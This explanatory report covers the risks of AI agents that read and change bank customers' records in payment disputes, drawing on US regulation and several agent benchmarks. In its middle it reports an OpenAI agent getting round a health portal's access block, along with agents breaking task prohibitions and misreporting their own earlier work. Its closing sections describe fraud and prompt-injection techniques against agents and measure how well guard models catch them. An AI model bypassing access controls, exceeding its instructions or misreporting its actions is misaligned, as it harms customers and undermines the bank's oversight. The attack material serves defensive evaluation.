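# Security and governance of AI agents that can read and change bank customers' records

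## What do these agents do in a bank, and what can they reach?

A payment dispute is a customer's claim that a payment was unauthorised or wrong, or that the merchant did not honour it. Traditionally, a bank employee reads the complaint, looks up the payment, asks the merchant for proof and decides whether the customer gets her money back. Software companies now sell banks AI agents that do some or nearly all of this work, and the agents need access to live customer records to do it. Banks are interested because there are so many disputes. According to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*, Mastercard puts the cost of processing one dispute at 9.08 to 10.32 dollars and expects 324 million chargebacks a year worldwide by 2028, 24 percent more than in 2025. In a chargeback, the customer's bank reclaims a disputed payment from the merchant's bank through the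 card network.

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, working out its own steps as it goes. Working out its own steps distinguishes an agent from the much simpler products that vendors also label AI. ServiceNow, a US company that sells workflow software to banks, distinguishes agents from "skills", which are single-step jobs such as summarising a case or drafting a reply.

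A language model only produces text, so it cannot open an account or move money by itself. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as one to look up a transaction or change an address. This request is known as a tool call. An ordinary program around the model passes it to the bank's system and returns the answer as text. The model reads the answer and writes the next request, repeating this until no steps remain. Whether a request succeeds depends on the login the program uses, not on anything inside the model.

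Read access lets an agent see data. Write access lets it change data or trigger an action such as a credit. When Salesforce launched its AI tools for disputes in 2024, it gave examples of both. A bank employee could ask the assistant to list a customer's recent transactions or to issue a provisional credit, which is money the bank returns to the customer while it investigates. The two requests look much alike to the person typing, but only the credit moves money. Read access is also risky, because an agent that has seen a customer's data can repeat it in a reply to someone else.

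### One disputed charge, step by step

A fictional US bank with 2 million customers receives 5,000 payment disputes a day. An AI agent handles them, making three changes to customer records per dispute, or 15,000 a day. One customer in 400 disputes a payment each day, a higher rate than the roughly one in 1,070 at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. That bank has about 16 million customers, according to its *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), and about 15,000 disputed payments a day, according to iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities*.

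A customer of the fictional bank finds a $480 charge from an online shop on her debit card. She writes in the bank's app that she never made the purchase.

| Step | What the agent reads | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Her message, her customer profile, her recent card payments | Opens a case file with the amount and the date of her notice |
| Classification | The transaction record: merchant, amount, card type, how the shop checked the card | Dispute type and reason code (the card network's label for the kind of claim) in the case file; card status, from active to blocked |
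| Evidence gathering | Her payment history, addresses, devices and earlier disputes; the card network's dispute system | Adds documents to the case file |
| Provisional credit | Account type, date of first deposit, interest terms | Account balance, up by 480 dollars |
| Chargeback | The case file and the network's eligibility rules | Files a claim in the card network's system, outside the bank |
| Decision | The merchant's reply and the whole case file | Outcome and reasons in the case file; a written explanation to the customer |
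| Record update | The outcome | Makes the credit final or takes it back, and adds the result to her dispute history |

The three changes to her own records are to the card status, the balance and the final treatment of the credit. The other entries go into the case file or to the card network.

Human staff use several programs to handle a dispute. In American Banker's *Who wins and loses with Visa's new dispute-management tool?*, Vidya Balakrishnan of ServiceNow describes an employee who starts in one program, moves to Visa's own dispute system, Visa Resolve Online, and then consults others. An agent uses the same systems through tool calls, so it needs a working login to each.

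How an agent classifies a customer's message has legal consequences. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, sets how and by when a bank must investigate reported errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes the relevant text and official commentary in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. Under these, a customer who asks for information in order to find out whether an error exists has reported an error, but one who only asks whether a payment went through has not. The two messages may differ by a few words, and if the agent misreads them, the bank may not notice that its deadline has begun to run.

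The law also means that an agent investigating a dispute needs to read more than the disputed transaction. For a debit card purchase, the CFPB commentary requires the bank to verify the information sent with the payment, for example by requesting a copy of the sales receipt. The equivalent text for credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, states that a reasonable investigation may include comparing the purchase with what the customer usually buys and the delivery address with the customer's home address.

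In the 480 dollar case, the shop contests the chargeback and sends a PDF containing an order form and a courier's record of a delivery to the customer's street. The agent has to read this file to reach a decision, even though its author stands to gain 480 dollars. The agent can also mistake text in such a file for instructions, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. By then the customer has probably had the provisional credit for some weeks and may have spent it.

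### The legal clock

Under Regulation E, the bank has 10 business days from receiving the customer's notice to determine whether an error occurred. A spoken notice counts, and the bank may not delay its investigation until she confirms in writing. It must report the result to her within three business days of finishing the investigation, and correct any error within one business day of finding it.

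A bank that cannot finish investigating within 10 business days may take up to 45 days from the notice if it credits the disputed amount to the customer's account within those first 10 business days, with interest if the account earns it. It must tell her about the credit within two business days of making it and give her full use of the money. The bank may hold back up to 50 dollars if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised transfer occurred and it has met the rule's conditions for making the customer liable. It owes no provisional credit if it asked for written confirmation of a spoken notice and received none within 10 business days, or if the account falls under the separate federal rules on securities credit.

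Certain payments get longer periods:

| Payment in dispute | Decide or give provisional credit within | Finish investigating within |
|---|---|---|
| Most electronic transfers | 10 business days | 45 days |
| Debit card purchases, including mail and telephone orders but not ATM withdrawals | 10 business days | 90 days |
| Transfers begun outside a US state | 10 business days | 90 days |
| Transfers within 30 days after the first deposit to the account | 20 business days | 90 days |

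The fictional bank has 10 business days to decide the 480 dollar case or credit the customer, and 90 days to finish investigating. Human staff miss these limits too. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, reports that examiners still find provisional credits that arrive late, leave out the interest or never arrive.

If the bank sides with the shop, it can take back the 480 dollars, but it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that she may ask for the documents it relied on. It must also notify her of the date and amount of the debit. For five business days after that notice, it must honour, without overdraft charges, any of her cheques and preauthorised transfers that it would have paid with the credit still in place. An agent that posts the reversal correctly but doesn't send the notice breaks the rule.

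Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, and the agent has different fields to change. The customer must give written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The bank must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute, and must resolve it within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first. Regulation Z does not require a provisional credit, but the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the bank may not try to collect it or report her as delinquent for withholding it. If she pays her card automatically from a deposit account, the bank must not deduct the disputed amount, as long as her notice arrived at least three business days before the payment date.

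The Regulation Z deadline is also final in a way that matters for automated credits. Once the period has passed, the CFPB commentary forbids the bank to reverse a credit it gave for the alleged error, even if new evidence shows that the customer was mistaken. (It may take back a duplicate, where the merchant has refunded her as well.)

Regulation Z treats undelivered goods as a billing error, but not complaints about the quality of goods the customer accepted. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include undelivered goods, so a debit card customer whose order never arrived depends on the card network's chargeback rules. The card type is therefore one of the first fields an agent has to get right.

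### What banks and vendors have in service

An agent can recommend an action for a person to take, draft a message or a change for a person to release, or execute the change itself through a tool call. The agents that banks describe publicly mostly draft, while vendors promise more on their sales pages.

Commonwealth Bank's disputes process shows how easily drafting a claim can be confused with deciding it. At a briefing in November 2024, iTnews reports, the bank's head of retail banking described a fully digital route for resolving disputes, designed to handle the queries that its new fraud alerts would prompt. In the more complex cases, AI helped draft the claim by filling gaps in what the customer had supplied, which made it easier to lodge. The bank's total is 15,000 disputed payments a day, and nothing in the briefing suggests that AI decides them. In *The dispute process*, the bank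 promises customers an answer to most disputes within 3 business days and allows up to 21 calendar days for others.

The bank has since added agents around that process. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes one that works out what a customer wants and routes the request to another AI tool or a member of staff. The bank says 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. That figure covers every kind of query and measures where conversations ended, not how many ended correctly. Commonwealth Bank's *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences* (2026) describes a second agent, which looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules. Staff give final approval, according to MPA's *CommBank rolls out AI agent as it probes $1bn mortgage fraud*. The bank's chatbot,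 Ceba, carries out customers' own instructions and handles over 200 tasks, including card activation and payments.

BNY, the New York bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, has gone furthest in treating agents as staff. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that by October 2025 it had over 100 "digital employees" with logins, email addresses and human managers. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* gives nearly 140. One of them repairs cross-border payments. It reads the vendor's address, uses a mapping service to work out, for example, which York the address refers to, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Another answers clients who ask why a transfer has not settled. It pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a manager. Microsoft reports that a check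 which took five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80 percent. Microsoft, which is a supplier to BNY, gives no error rate. The work resembles handling consumer disputes, which also involves finding a record, comparing it with outside evidence and correcting a field.

Among the vendors, Gradient Labs makes the broadest claim. Its *Automate your disputes workflow end-to-end* describes an agent that takes in a dispute, classifies it, reviews the evidence, asks the customer for anything missing and recommends an outcome. A bank employee then approves or overrides the recommendation in one action. After approval, the agent files the chargeback directly with the card network and informs the customer. The company advertises 98 percent accuracy without defining accuracy or describing a test. It also advertises that analysts will spend seconds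 reviewing a case instead of half an hour or more working on it, which would leave them little time to find a mistake in a file they have not read.

ServiceNow's documentation for its own products describes agents that recommend decisions and one that carries out a task itself. *Resolve ACH disputes with AI agents* (2026) is a manual for disputes over payments made through ACH, the US system for bank-to-bank transfers. The agent recommends a decision, and an employee either applies it or gives a reason for deciding otherwise. People also make the final decisions in *Standalone AI agents in Financial Services Operations*. However, one of the four agents in *ACH dispute AI agents overview* (2026) generates and sends the notices that tell customers of a return, a denial or a request for documents.

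ServiceNow's sales page for the product it built with Visa, *Discover the first end-to-end disputes management workflow*, advertises "automated credits, card blocks, and chargebacks". This need not contradict the manuals, since conventional code may post the credit after an employee accepts a recommendation, and the Visa product covers cards as well as bank transfers. But a bank could not tell from the page whether a language model, a fixed rule or a person releases the money. When American Banker covered the product, ServiceNow did not name any bank using it, though Balakrishnan said some were joining.

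Salesforce's 2024 tools draft emails to customers about disputes. They include an assistant that issues a credit or starts a fee reversal when an employee asks.

### How far the login extends

An agent's reach is the set of accounts it could read or change if it were faulty or hijacked. Its login permissions determine that reach, so its routine work is a poor guide to it. Many bank programs use a service account, a login that belongs to the program and often has the same broad permissions for every case. The alternative is a case-scoped credential, a short-lived permission that covers only the customer and actions of one case.

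BNY limits its agents' access by team. According to HR Grapevine (2025), chief information officer Leigh-Ann Russell said the bank runs several copies of each digital employee and places each copy in one team, so that none has broad access across the company. OpenAI, another supplier, mentions access controls for the same agents. The team limit does restrict each agent, but much less than a limit to a single case would, because the agents can use the same applications as their human colleagues, and a payments team can presumably open a great many payments.

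Disputes work makes it hard to keep an agent's access narrow. Gradient Labs' agent checks an account for earlier claims and for signs of a repeat claimant. ServiceNow lists previous dispute cases among its agent's tools, so work on one customer's claim can draw on other customers' files. Its merchant-analysis agent also searches the web. To handle the 480 dollar charge, the fictional bank's agent needs one customer's records, some history of the shop and permission to make three changes. But if it runs on a service account built for the whole queue, the same login can block the card or change the balance of any of the 2 million customers.

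## How do agents mishandle disputes when nobody is attacking them?

An agent's login that opens 2 million accounts is a risk even without an attacker, because agents make mistakes in ordinary work. They can dispute the wrong payment, as human staff also do, or post the same credit twice, which is more typical of software. Banks and vendors publish little about how often these mistakes happen. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with invented records, usually with a second language model playing the customer.

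### The wrong dispute type

The customer in the 480 dollar case wrote that she never made the purchase. The agent should record an unauthorised debit card purchase, which gives the bank 10 business days to decide or to credit her. Other entries start a different clock, or none:

| What the agent records | What happens to the 480 dollar case |
|---|---|
| A question about a payment | No case opens, and the 10 business days run out unnoticed |
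| Goods that never arrived | The agent treats the claim as outside Regulation E and gives no provisional credit |
| A credit card purchase | The agent follows Regulation Z and gives no provisional credit |
| A purchase on a newly opened account | The agent allows 20 business days instead of 10, so the credit may come two weeks late |
| An ordinary electronic transfer | The agent allows 45 days for the investigation instead of 90, and the bank finishes early |

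The legal deadline depends on what the customer reported, regardless of what the agent enters. In the first four rows, the bank can therefore miss the deadline while its own system shows no problem, whereas the last error costs her nothing.

A customer's words can suggest the wrong category. In one test case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the agent must cancel it because of the bank's policy for that card and the card's recent transactions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around requests like this. Its invented bank, τ-Banking, has 698 policy documents and 97 tasks, including disputes and replacement cards. The agent has to search the documents for the rules and for 51 of its tools, which appear only there. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent solves a task if the bank's records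 end up in the correct state.

The best model in the original test, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. Even when the researchers supplied the necessary documents at the start, the best result was 39.7 percent, by Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues also observed that some models settle on an early guess about what the customer wants instead of asking. This mostly wasted time in their test, but in a dispute it could commit the agent to the wrong category before the investigation begins.

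Scores have risen quickly since then. Victor Barres, who helped to build the benchmark, put the best result at 37.4 percent in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists three models just above 50 percent, led by Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3, but even the leader fails almost half the tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the tasks itself, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. A disputes agent should do better than a general customer service agent because its job is narrower, but these scores are a reason to test its grasp of the bank's rules separately from its grasp of English.

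### Missing and invented evidence

The shop's PDF in the $480 case contains a courier's record of a delivery to the customer's street, but the record doesn't give the house number. If the agent overlooks the record, the bank may refund a purchase she really made. If the agent writes in the case file that the courier delivered to her address, it has invented the fact that decides the case.

An agent can also find the evidence and then fail to use it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which a simulated customer asked Grok 4.6 for the status of an order. The agent demanded a PIN, although the task didn't mention one, so the simulated customer made one up. The agent tried it 18 times, and the system rejected it every time. Meanwhile, the agent looked up the order and found that its status was "Delivered", but it never told the customer. It was still asking for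 the PIN when the run reached its ten-minute limit.

That run came from an earlier trial. For the main test, Banerjee and his co-authors, who work at Salesforce, ran sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks in nine business areas, including payments and customer support. They checked the agent's reply to the customer and, where a task called for it, the tool calls, their order and the final records. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed every check on 83.6 percent of the tasks. For the four systems the researchers examined most closely, checking only the replies would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, because in about one task in ten the customer got a satisfactory answer but the work behind it was wrong.

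Invented evidence is harder to measure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a banking support task adapted from the same family of tests as τ-Banking. It reports groundedness, meaning whether the agent's statements rest on what it retrieved, but doesn't count it toward the score. The score depends on the final records or action and on whether the agent told the customer the required facts. An agent could therefore write a false sentence about the courier and still get full marks. A bank employee would have to open the original PDF to notice the mistake.

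### The wrong customer or the wrong transaction

Suppose the shop charged the customer 480 dollars twice in one month, once for an order she placed and once for the order she denies. The agent mistakenly disputes the charge for the order she placed. The merchant, amount and customer all match, so nothing in the file looks odd. The shop then sends proof of a genuine purchase and wins the dispute, and the bank takes back her credit. If the agent instead opens the record of another customer with the same name, it can block that customer's card and pay the 480 dollars into their account.

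Banerjee and colleagues checked the details that agents put into their tool calls, such as the account number or the amount. In tasks with such a check, the details were right 70.2 to 90.7 percent of the time across systems. The failures include tasks in which the agent never made the necessary call, so the failure rate is only an upper limit on how often details were wrong, and it is little help in estimating how often agents chose the wrong customer. The range does show that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model.

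### The same action twice

An agent asks the bank's system to credit a customer 480 dollars. The system posts the credit, but its reply gets lost or arrives too late. The agent sees only the error message it would see if the credit had failed, so it tries again, and the customer receives a total of 960 dollars. If the shop later wins the dispute and the agent takes back only one credit, the customer keeps the extra 480 dollars. If the agent takes back both, she may already have spent the money.

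An agent can repeat a transaction even when no reply was lost. In a run that Banerjee and colleagues recorded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simulated customer asked for a payment of $15.50. The agent correctly took the payment, sent the receipt, added 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't returned, and the agent wrongly replied that it had made up its earlier results. A few messages later it ran the whole sequence again, which created a second transaction and brought the points to 310.

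The agent made the right calls in the right order and gave the customer the right number of points, so it passed those checks. The language model that judged the conversation flagged no contradiction, although the agent had made a payment and then denied it. The run failed only the check on the final balance. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the final records, so duplicates in other tasks could have gone unnoticed. The researchers chose this run as an illustration and give no rate for duplicates.

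### The missing notice

An agent can break the rules even when every record it leaves is correct. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how often this happens. In its opening example, a bank wants customers to confirm spoken complaints in writing. Regulation E allows this, but when a customer complains, the bank must tell her about the requirement and give her the address to send the confirmation to. Two agents file identical disputes, so a test that checks only the filed dispute passes both, even though only one agent gave the customer this information.

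The customer with the 480 dollar charge complained in writing, so she needs no such notice. If she had phoned and the agent hadn't told her to confirm in writing, she could have lost the provisional credit. After 10 business days the agent would find no letter on file and withhold the money, even though the exemption only covers a bank that asked for the letter. A missing notice at the end of the case would hurt her more directly. If the agent took back the 480 dollars without telling her, she could write a rent cheque that bounces.

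CXBench has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields. The researchers extracted 53 rules from published regulations and noted what evidence in a conversation would show that the agent had complied with each one. The agent receives policy instructions and tools, talks to a simulated customer and prepares a draft, for example of a dispute. A separate program submits the draft once the customer has confirmed details such as the transaction and the amount. The researchers also tried letting one model submit drafts itself.

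Each run then gets two verdicts, one on the outcome and one on the process. A program judges the outcome by checking whether the final records match what the customer wanted. To judge the process, fixed code checks the order of the steps and the agent's permissions, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares the conversation with a checklist. Any failed item, however minor, means the process fails. A false-pass is a run with the right outcome and a failed process.

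Seven models attempted every task once, which makes 840 runs, 140 of them in banking.

| Field | Runs | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 140 | 132 | 8 | 124 |
| Government benefits | 140 | 118 | 6 | 112 |
| Insurance | 140 | 113 | 25 | 88 |
| Utilities | 140 | 106 | 37 | 69 |
| Telecommunications | 140 | 94 | 37 | 57 |
| Healthcare | 140 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
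| All | 840 | 582 | 116 | 466 |

In banking, agents reached the right outcome in 94.29 percent of the runs, but they also passed the process checks in only 5.71 percent. A bank that tested only outcomes would have thought the agents were nearly ready for service. It might also have bought the wrong model, because the models rank differently when process is included. Across all fields, GPT-5.4 came fifth of the seven on outcomes but second on the combined measure, with 20.83 percent, just behind GLM-5.1 with 21.67 percent.

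The 5.71 percent figure depends on an AI judge that makes mistakes. A human expert marked 120 of the runs and agreed with the judge on 88.3 percent of them. The judge passed 10 runs that the expert failed and failed 4 that the expert passed, so it was somewhat too lenient, and harsh judging alone is unlikely to explain the low figure. But all 120 runs came from one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on other runs.

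The benchmark's rules are a more serious limitation. Software engineers reviewed its reading of the regulations, and Yu and colleagues state that a failed check does not establish that the agent broke the law. Some checks come from company procedures or the design of the test. For instance, the written-confirmation task requires the agent to give the notice before asking the customer to confirm the draft, but Regulation E doesn't mention drafts. An agent that gave the notice slightly later in the same call would fail the check, though it might well satisfy a regulator.

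The test also leaves out the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra served only as a second judge, and using its marks changed the combined rate for six of the models from 13.89 to 14.72 percent. No Claude or Gemini model took part. The oldest model tested, GPT-4o mini, scored only 2.5 percent, so newer models will probably do better than those tested, but we don't know by how much. The gap between 94 and 6 percent is too wide for these limitations to explain, although the exact figure means little outside the benchmark.

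CXBench's high outcome rate also calls for caution, because the best models still fail about half of τ-Banking's tasks. CXBench gives agents their instructions and tools at the start, while τ-Banking's agents have to find many of them among nearly 700 documents. A bank that gives its disputes agent a short and complete rulebook can reasonably hope for outcomes closer to CXBench's. τ-Banking's scores show little about the process agents follow. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same tasks, reports that a program grades them by comparing the final database with a prepared answer. Omitting a notice would count against the agent only if the omission changed the database.

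### Going beyond the instruction

Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for in order to finish a job. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise was looking for answers about Australian health data and government spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, it requested information from the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the portal denied access. The agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public.

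Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". The company learned of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September by messaging a general inbox. Australia was still investigating when these reports appeared, and they do not explain how the agent got round the restriction.

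No attacker was involved, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone told the agent to break in. It was trying to answer a question, and the portal blocked its access to the information. A disputes agent will often face the same problem, because some evidence is always missing. To find out whether a relative made the 480 dollar purchase, it might open the account of the customer's husband. If it used a service account, it wouldn't need to bypass any controls, because that login already has access to his account. With write access, it could also exceed its instructions, for example by disputing three earlier charges from the same shop that the customer never complained about.

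One incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. The closest estimate comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who put explicit prohibitions into 165 of their tasks, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must not change. Across all sixteen systems, agents broke at least one prohibition in 232 of 2,640 runs (8.8 percent), counting attempts that the tool refused. In some of these tasks the simulated customer pushes for the forbidden action, so the figure includes both agents that overstepped unprompted and agents that gave in.

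Obeying prohibitions is also easy for an agent that gets little done. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest compliance rate, at 95.2 percent, but ranked fourteenth of the sixteen on completed tasks.

### From one step to 5,000 cases a day

If a dispute takes 12 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will get all 12 right about 89 percent of the time (0.99¹²), assuming errors are independent. If a single error spoils a case, the fictional bank, with its 5,000 disputes a day, would mishandle roughly 570 of them daily. To get only 1 percent of cases wrong, the agent would need to get each step right 99.92 percent of the time, and the bank would still have 50 wrong cases a day. Longer tasks fail more often. The longest one in τ-Banking takes 33 tool calls, and if each succeeds 99 percent of the time, all of them succeed only 72 percent of the time.

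Errors can matter less in real cases, because some are caught along the way. In one payment run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, a customer asked to move 1,000 dollars from an account that held 180. The validation tool rejected the amount, the agent explained why, and the customer changed it to 50 dollars, which went through. A bank's systems already reject many impossible transfers, but they won't detect a missing notice unless somebody builds a check for it.

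Repeated tests show that the assumption of independent errors is also too simple. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If all tasks in τ-Banking were equally hard, an agent with a pass^1 of 25.5 percent would have a pass^4 of 0.255 to the fourth power, or 0.4 percent. The best pass^4 that Shi and colleagues measured was 13.4 percent. This is far below 25.5 percent, so one successful attempt is weak evidence that the next will succeed. It is also far above 0.4 percent, so agents must solve some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time.

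CRM-Agent-Bench shows the same pattern, with higher success rates. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 85.5 percent of the tasks on average and 78.2 percent in all three rounds. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 63 percent. The model solved 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, so the totals don't reveal that in the third round it failed 15 tasks it had solved in the second and solved 15 it had failed.

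*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise that it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The paper argues that a more capable system isn't automatically more reliable. In the three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, GPT-5.4 Nano solved more tasks on average than Claude Haiku 4.5 (79.6 percent against 77.0), but it solved fewer tasks all three times (67.6 percent against 68.7). The differences are small and there were only three rounds, so this is weak evidence for the argument.

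At the fictional bank, an inconsistent agent can give two customers with the same complaint different answers on the same day. Consistent failure may be worse, because if the agent misreads one kind of document every time, most of the 50 wrong cases a day will affect the same sort of customer, such as those whose courier records name the street but not the house.

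## How can a caller or a document make the agent act against the bank?

If an agent misjudges the same kind of case every time, a fraudster who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. The fraudster can call and lie to the agent, much as fraudsters lie to bank staff. They can also use prompt injection, placing instructions in text the agent reads, such as a merchant's PDF, a payment reference or a case note, without having to speak to the agent.

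In the 480-dollar case, either side could cheat. The customer may have bought the goods and be lying about it. Her message then contains a false story but no hidden command, and the agent has to check the story against the evidence. The shop could address a passage in its PDF to the agent to try to get the dispute settled in the shop's favour.

### Deceiving the agent in conversation

*τ-Knowledge*, the benchmark with the invented bank and its 698 policy documents, tests whether agents can serve honest customers. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests agents at the same bank against fraudsters. The agent has 17 tools and can use them to verify a caller's identity, change a PIN, unfreeze a card, transfer money, file a dispute or grant a credit. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller from a script that sets the caller's goal, knowledge and pressure tactics.

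The researchers wrote 150 attacks by hand and scored four agents on 107 of them. Ninety of the 107 cover ten kinds of fraud, with nine attacks for each kind. The other 17 are chained attacks, in which something the caller did or admitted earlier makes a later, ordinary-looking request unsafe.

The agent defends a case only if it meets every requirement the researchers set for it. Refusing is rarely enough, because the agent must typically also recognise the sign of fraud, reveal no protected data and give the right reason if it passes the case to a person.

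| Cases defended | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money mules | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Scams in which the real customer authorises the payment | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| First-party fraud | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Prompt injection | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Chained attacks | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
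| All 107 attacks | 64.5% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

A money mule moves criminals' money through her own account. Together, the four agents defended against 5 of 36 money-mule attacks, compared with 27 of 36 prompt injections. A mule's request probably gets through more easily because it resembles normal banking, whereas a command inside a customer record looks out of place.

First-party fraud, in which customers cheat their own bank, matters most for disputes because customers can dispute purchases they made. The agents defended against it in 16 of 36 cases. In a real dispute, the agent could not just turn away a customer it suspected, because Regulation E requires the bank to investigate her claim. The agent would have to find the record that contradicts her story before deciding.

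In these runs, the search tool was set up to return the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policy itself, its score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 percent. Pai and Xian plausibly attribute the drop to poor searching, but they had listed the required documents for only 21 of the 107 attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

All the scores are preliminary. Each agent faced each attack once, and GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and graded the transcripts. No program checked the records, so the grader may have passed an agent that made an unsafe change and then wrote a cautious reply. An agent also failed the case if it stopped the fraud but gave the wrong reason, so a score of 49.5 percent doesn't mean that about half the fraud attempts succeeded.

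The test also included no legitimate customers, so an agent lost nothing by being too suspicious. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, which sells tools for AI agents and has a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection. None of the four models is among the most capable now available. A human fraudster may well be more inventive than GPT-5.4 Nano.

### Proof of identity is not permission

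FraudBench may be most useful to a bank for two distinctions that don't depend on its exact scores. The first is between verifying a caller's identity and approving her request. FraudBench's bank verifies callers by matching two of four personal details. A thief who has phished those details passes the check, and so does a genuine customer whom a fraudster is coaching.

An honest customer can also ask for something she isn't entitled to. In ten of the attacks, the caller meets every rule but one. She may ask for a cash-machine limit 10 dollars above the maximum, or try to open another dispute when she has already reached the limit for her type of account. An agent that treats a passed identity check as permission for any request will wrongly approve these. In the 480 dollar case, a thief with the customer's details might ask the agent to change the phone number on her file. The bank would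 then send its messages about the dispute to the thief.

The second distinction is between a request that is valid by itself and one that is safe given what came before. A customer is normally allowed to move money between her own accounts, but if she has just said that the money is another company's payroll, the transfer may be part of a laundering scheme. A correct recovery code is also less convincing when it comes right after one that was almost correct.

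All four agents did worse on the chained attacks, which take several steps, than on the other 90. Chained attacks also worked well against older models. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) combined prompt injection with conventional software attacks and reported success rates of 91 to 96 percent for chained attacks.

A disputes agent could face the same problem. Suppose a customer asks whether she can get a refund for a purchase her husband made with her permission. The agent tells her that such a purchase isn't unauthorised, and she then writes that she doesn't recognise the charge. Her second message would be a valid dispute on its own, so the agent needs to still have the first message and connect the two. FraudBench grades one conversation at a time, but a real customer can hang up, call again and reach an agent that has no record of her earlier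 question, unless the bank has stored it where the agent will look.

### Attacks that change the records

FraudBench's published scores depend on reading transcripts. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks what agents did to the records. It uses 31 isolated test settings based on real regulatory cases in lending, insurance, payments and other areas. Each setting has a database the agent can change and three to five known weaknesses, such as a way around an approval rule. An attack succeeds if the agent's tool calls, the resulting records and the conversation meet preset conditions for that weakness.

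There are 107 weaknesses in all, which matches the number of attacks in FraudBench only by coincidence. The researchers attacked each weakness with eight techniques, making 856 attacks. The techniques included trying to override the agent's instructions, disguising a request in code, asking the agent to play a role with looser rules, claiming false authority and appealing to the agent's sympathy.

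| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The table shows five of the ten models, including the most and least vulnerable. The second column of figures is closer to what a bank faces, because a fraudster who fails with one technique can try another. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, although single attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sonnet. In the four payment settings, the success rate ranged from 6.2 percent for Sonnet to 41.1 percent for Qwen3-Max and another Qwen model.

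Persuasion generally worked better than technical disguise. Role-playing succeeded in 64.5 percent of attempts against Qwen3-Max, and encoded text in 41.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most vulnerable to requests that escalated gradually over several messages, which succeeded 14 percent of the time. A filter that looks for strange characters or known phrases would probably miss both role-playing and gradual escalation, because each message can look like normal business.

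Yang and colleagues also tried three AI models that screen requests for attacks. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61.1 percent of the attacks but also flagged 29.9 percent of the legitimate requests. At the fictional bank, which handles 5,000 disputes a day, that rate would flag about 1,500 legitimate disputes daily. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged fewer legitimate requests, 12.2 percent, but caught only 22.1 percent of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 did worse than chance in this test, flagging a larger share of the legitimate requests than of the attacks.

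The success rates don't measure how much harm an attack would do, because they count a minor breach the same as a fraudulent approval. Most of the models are also at least a generation old.
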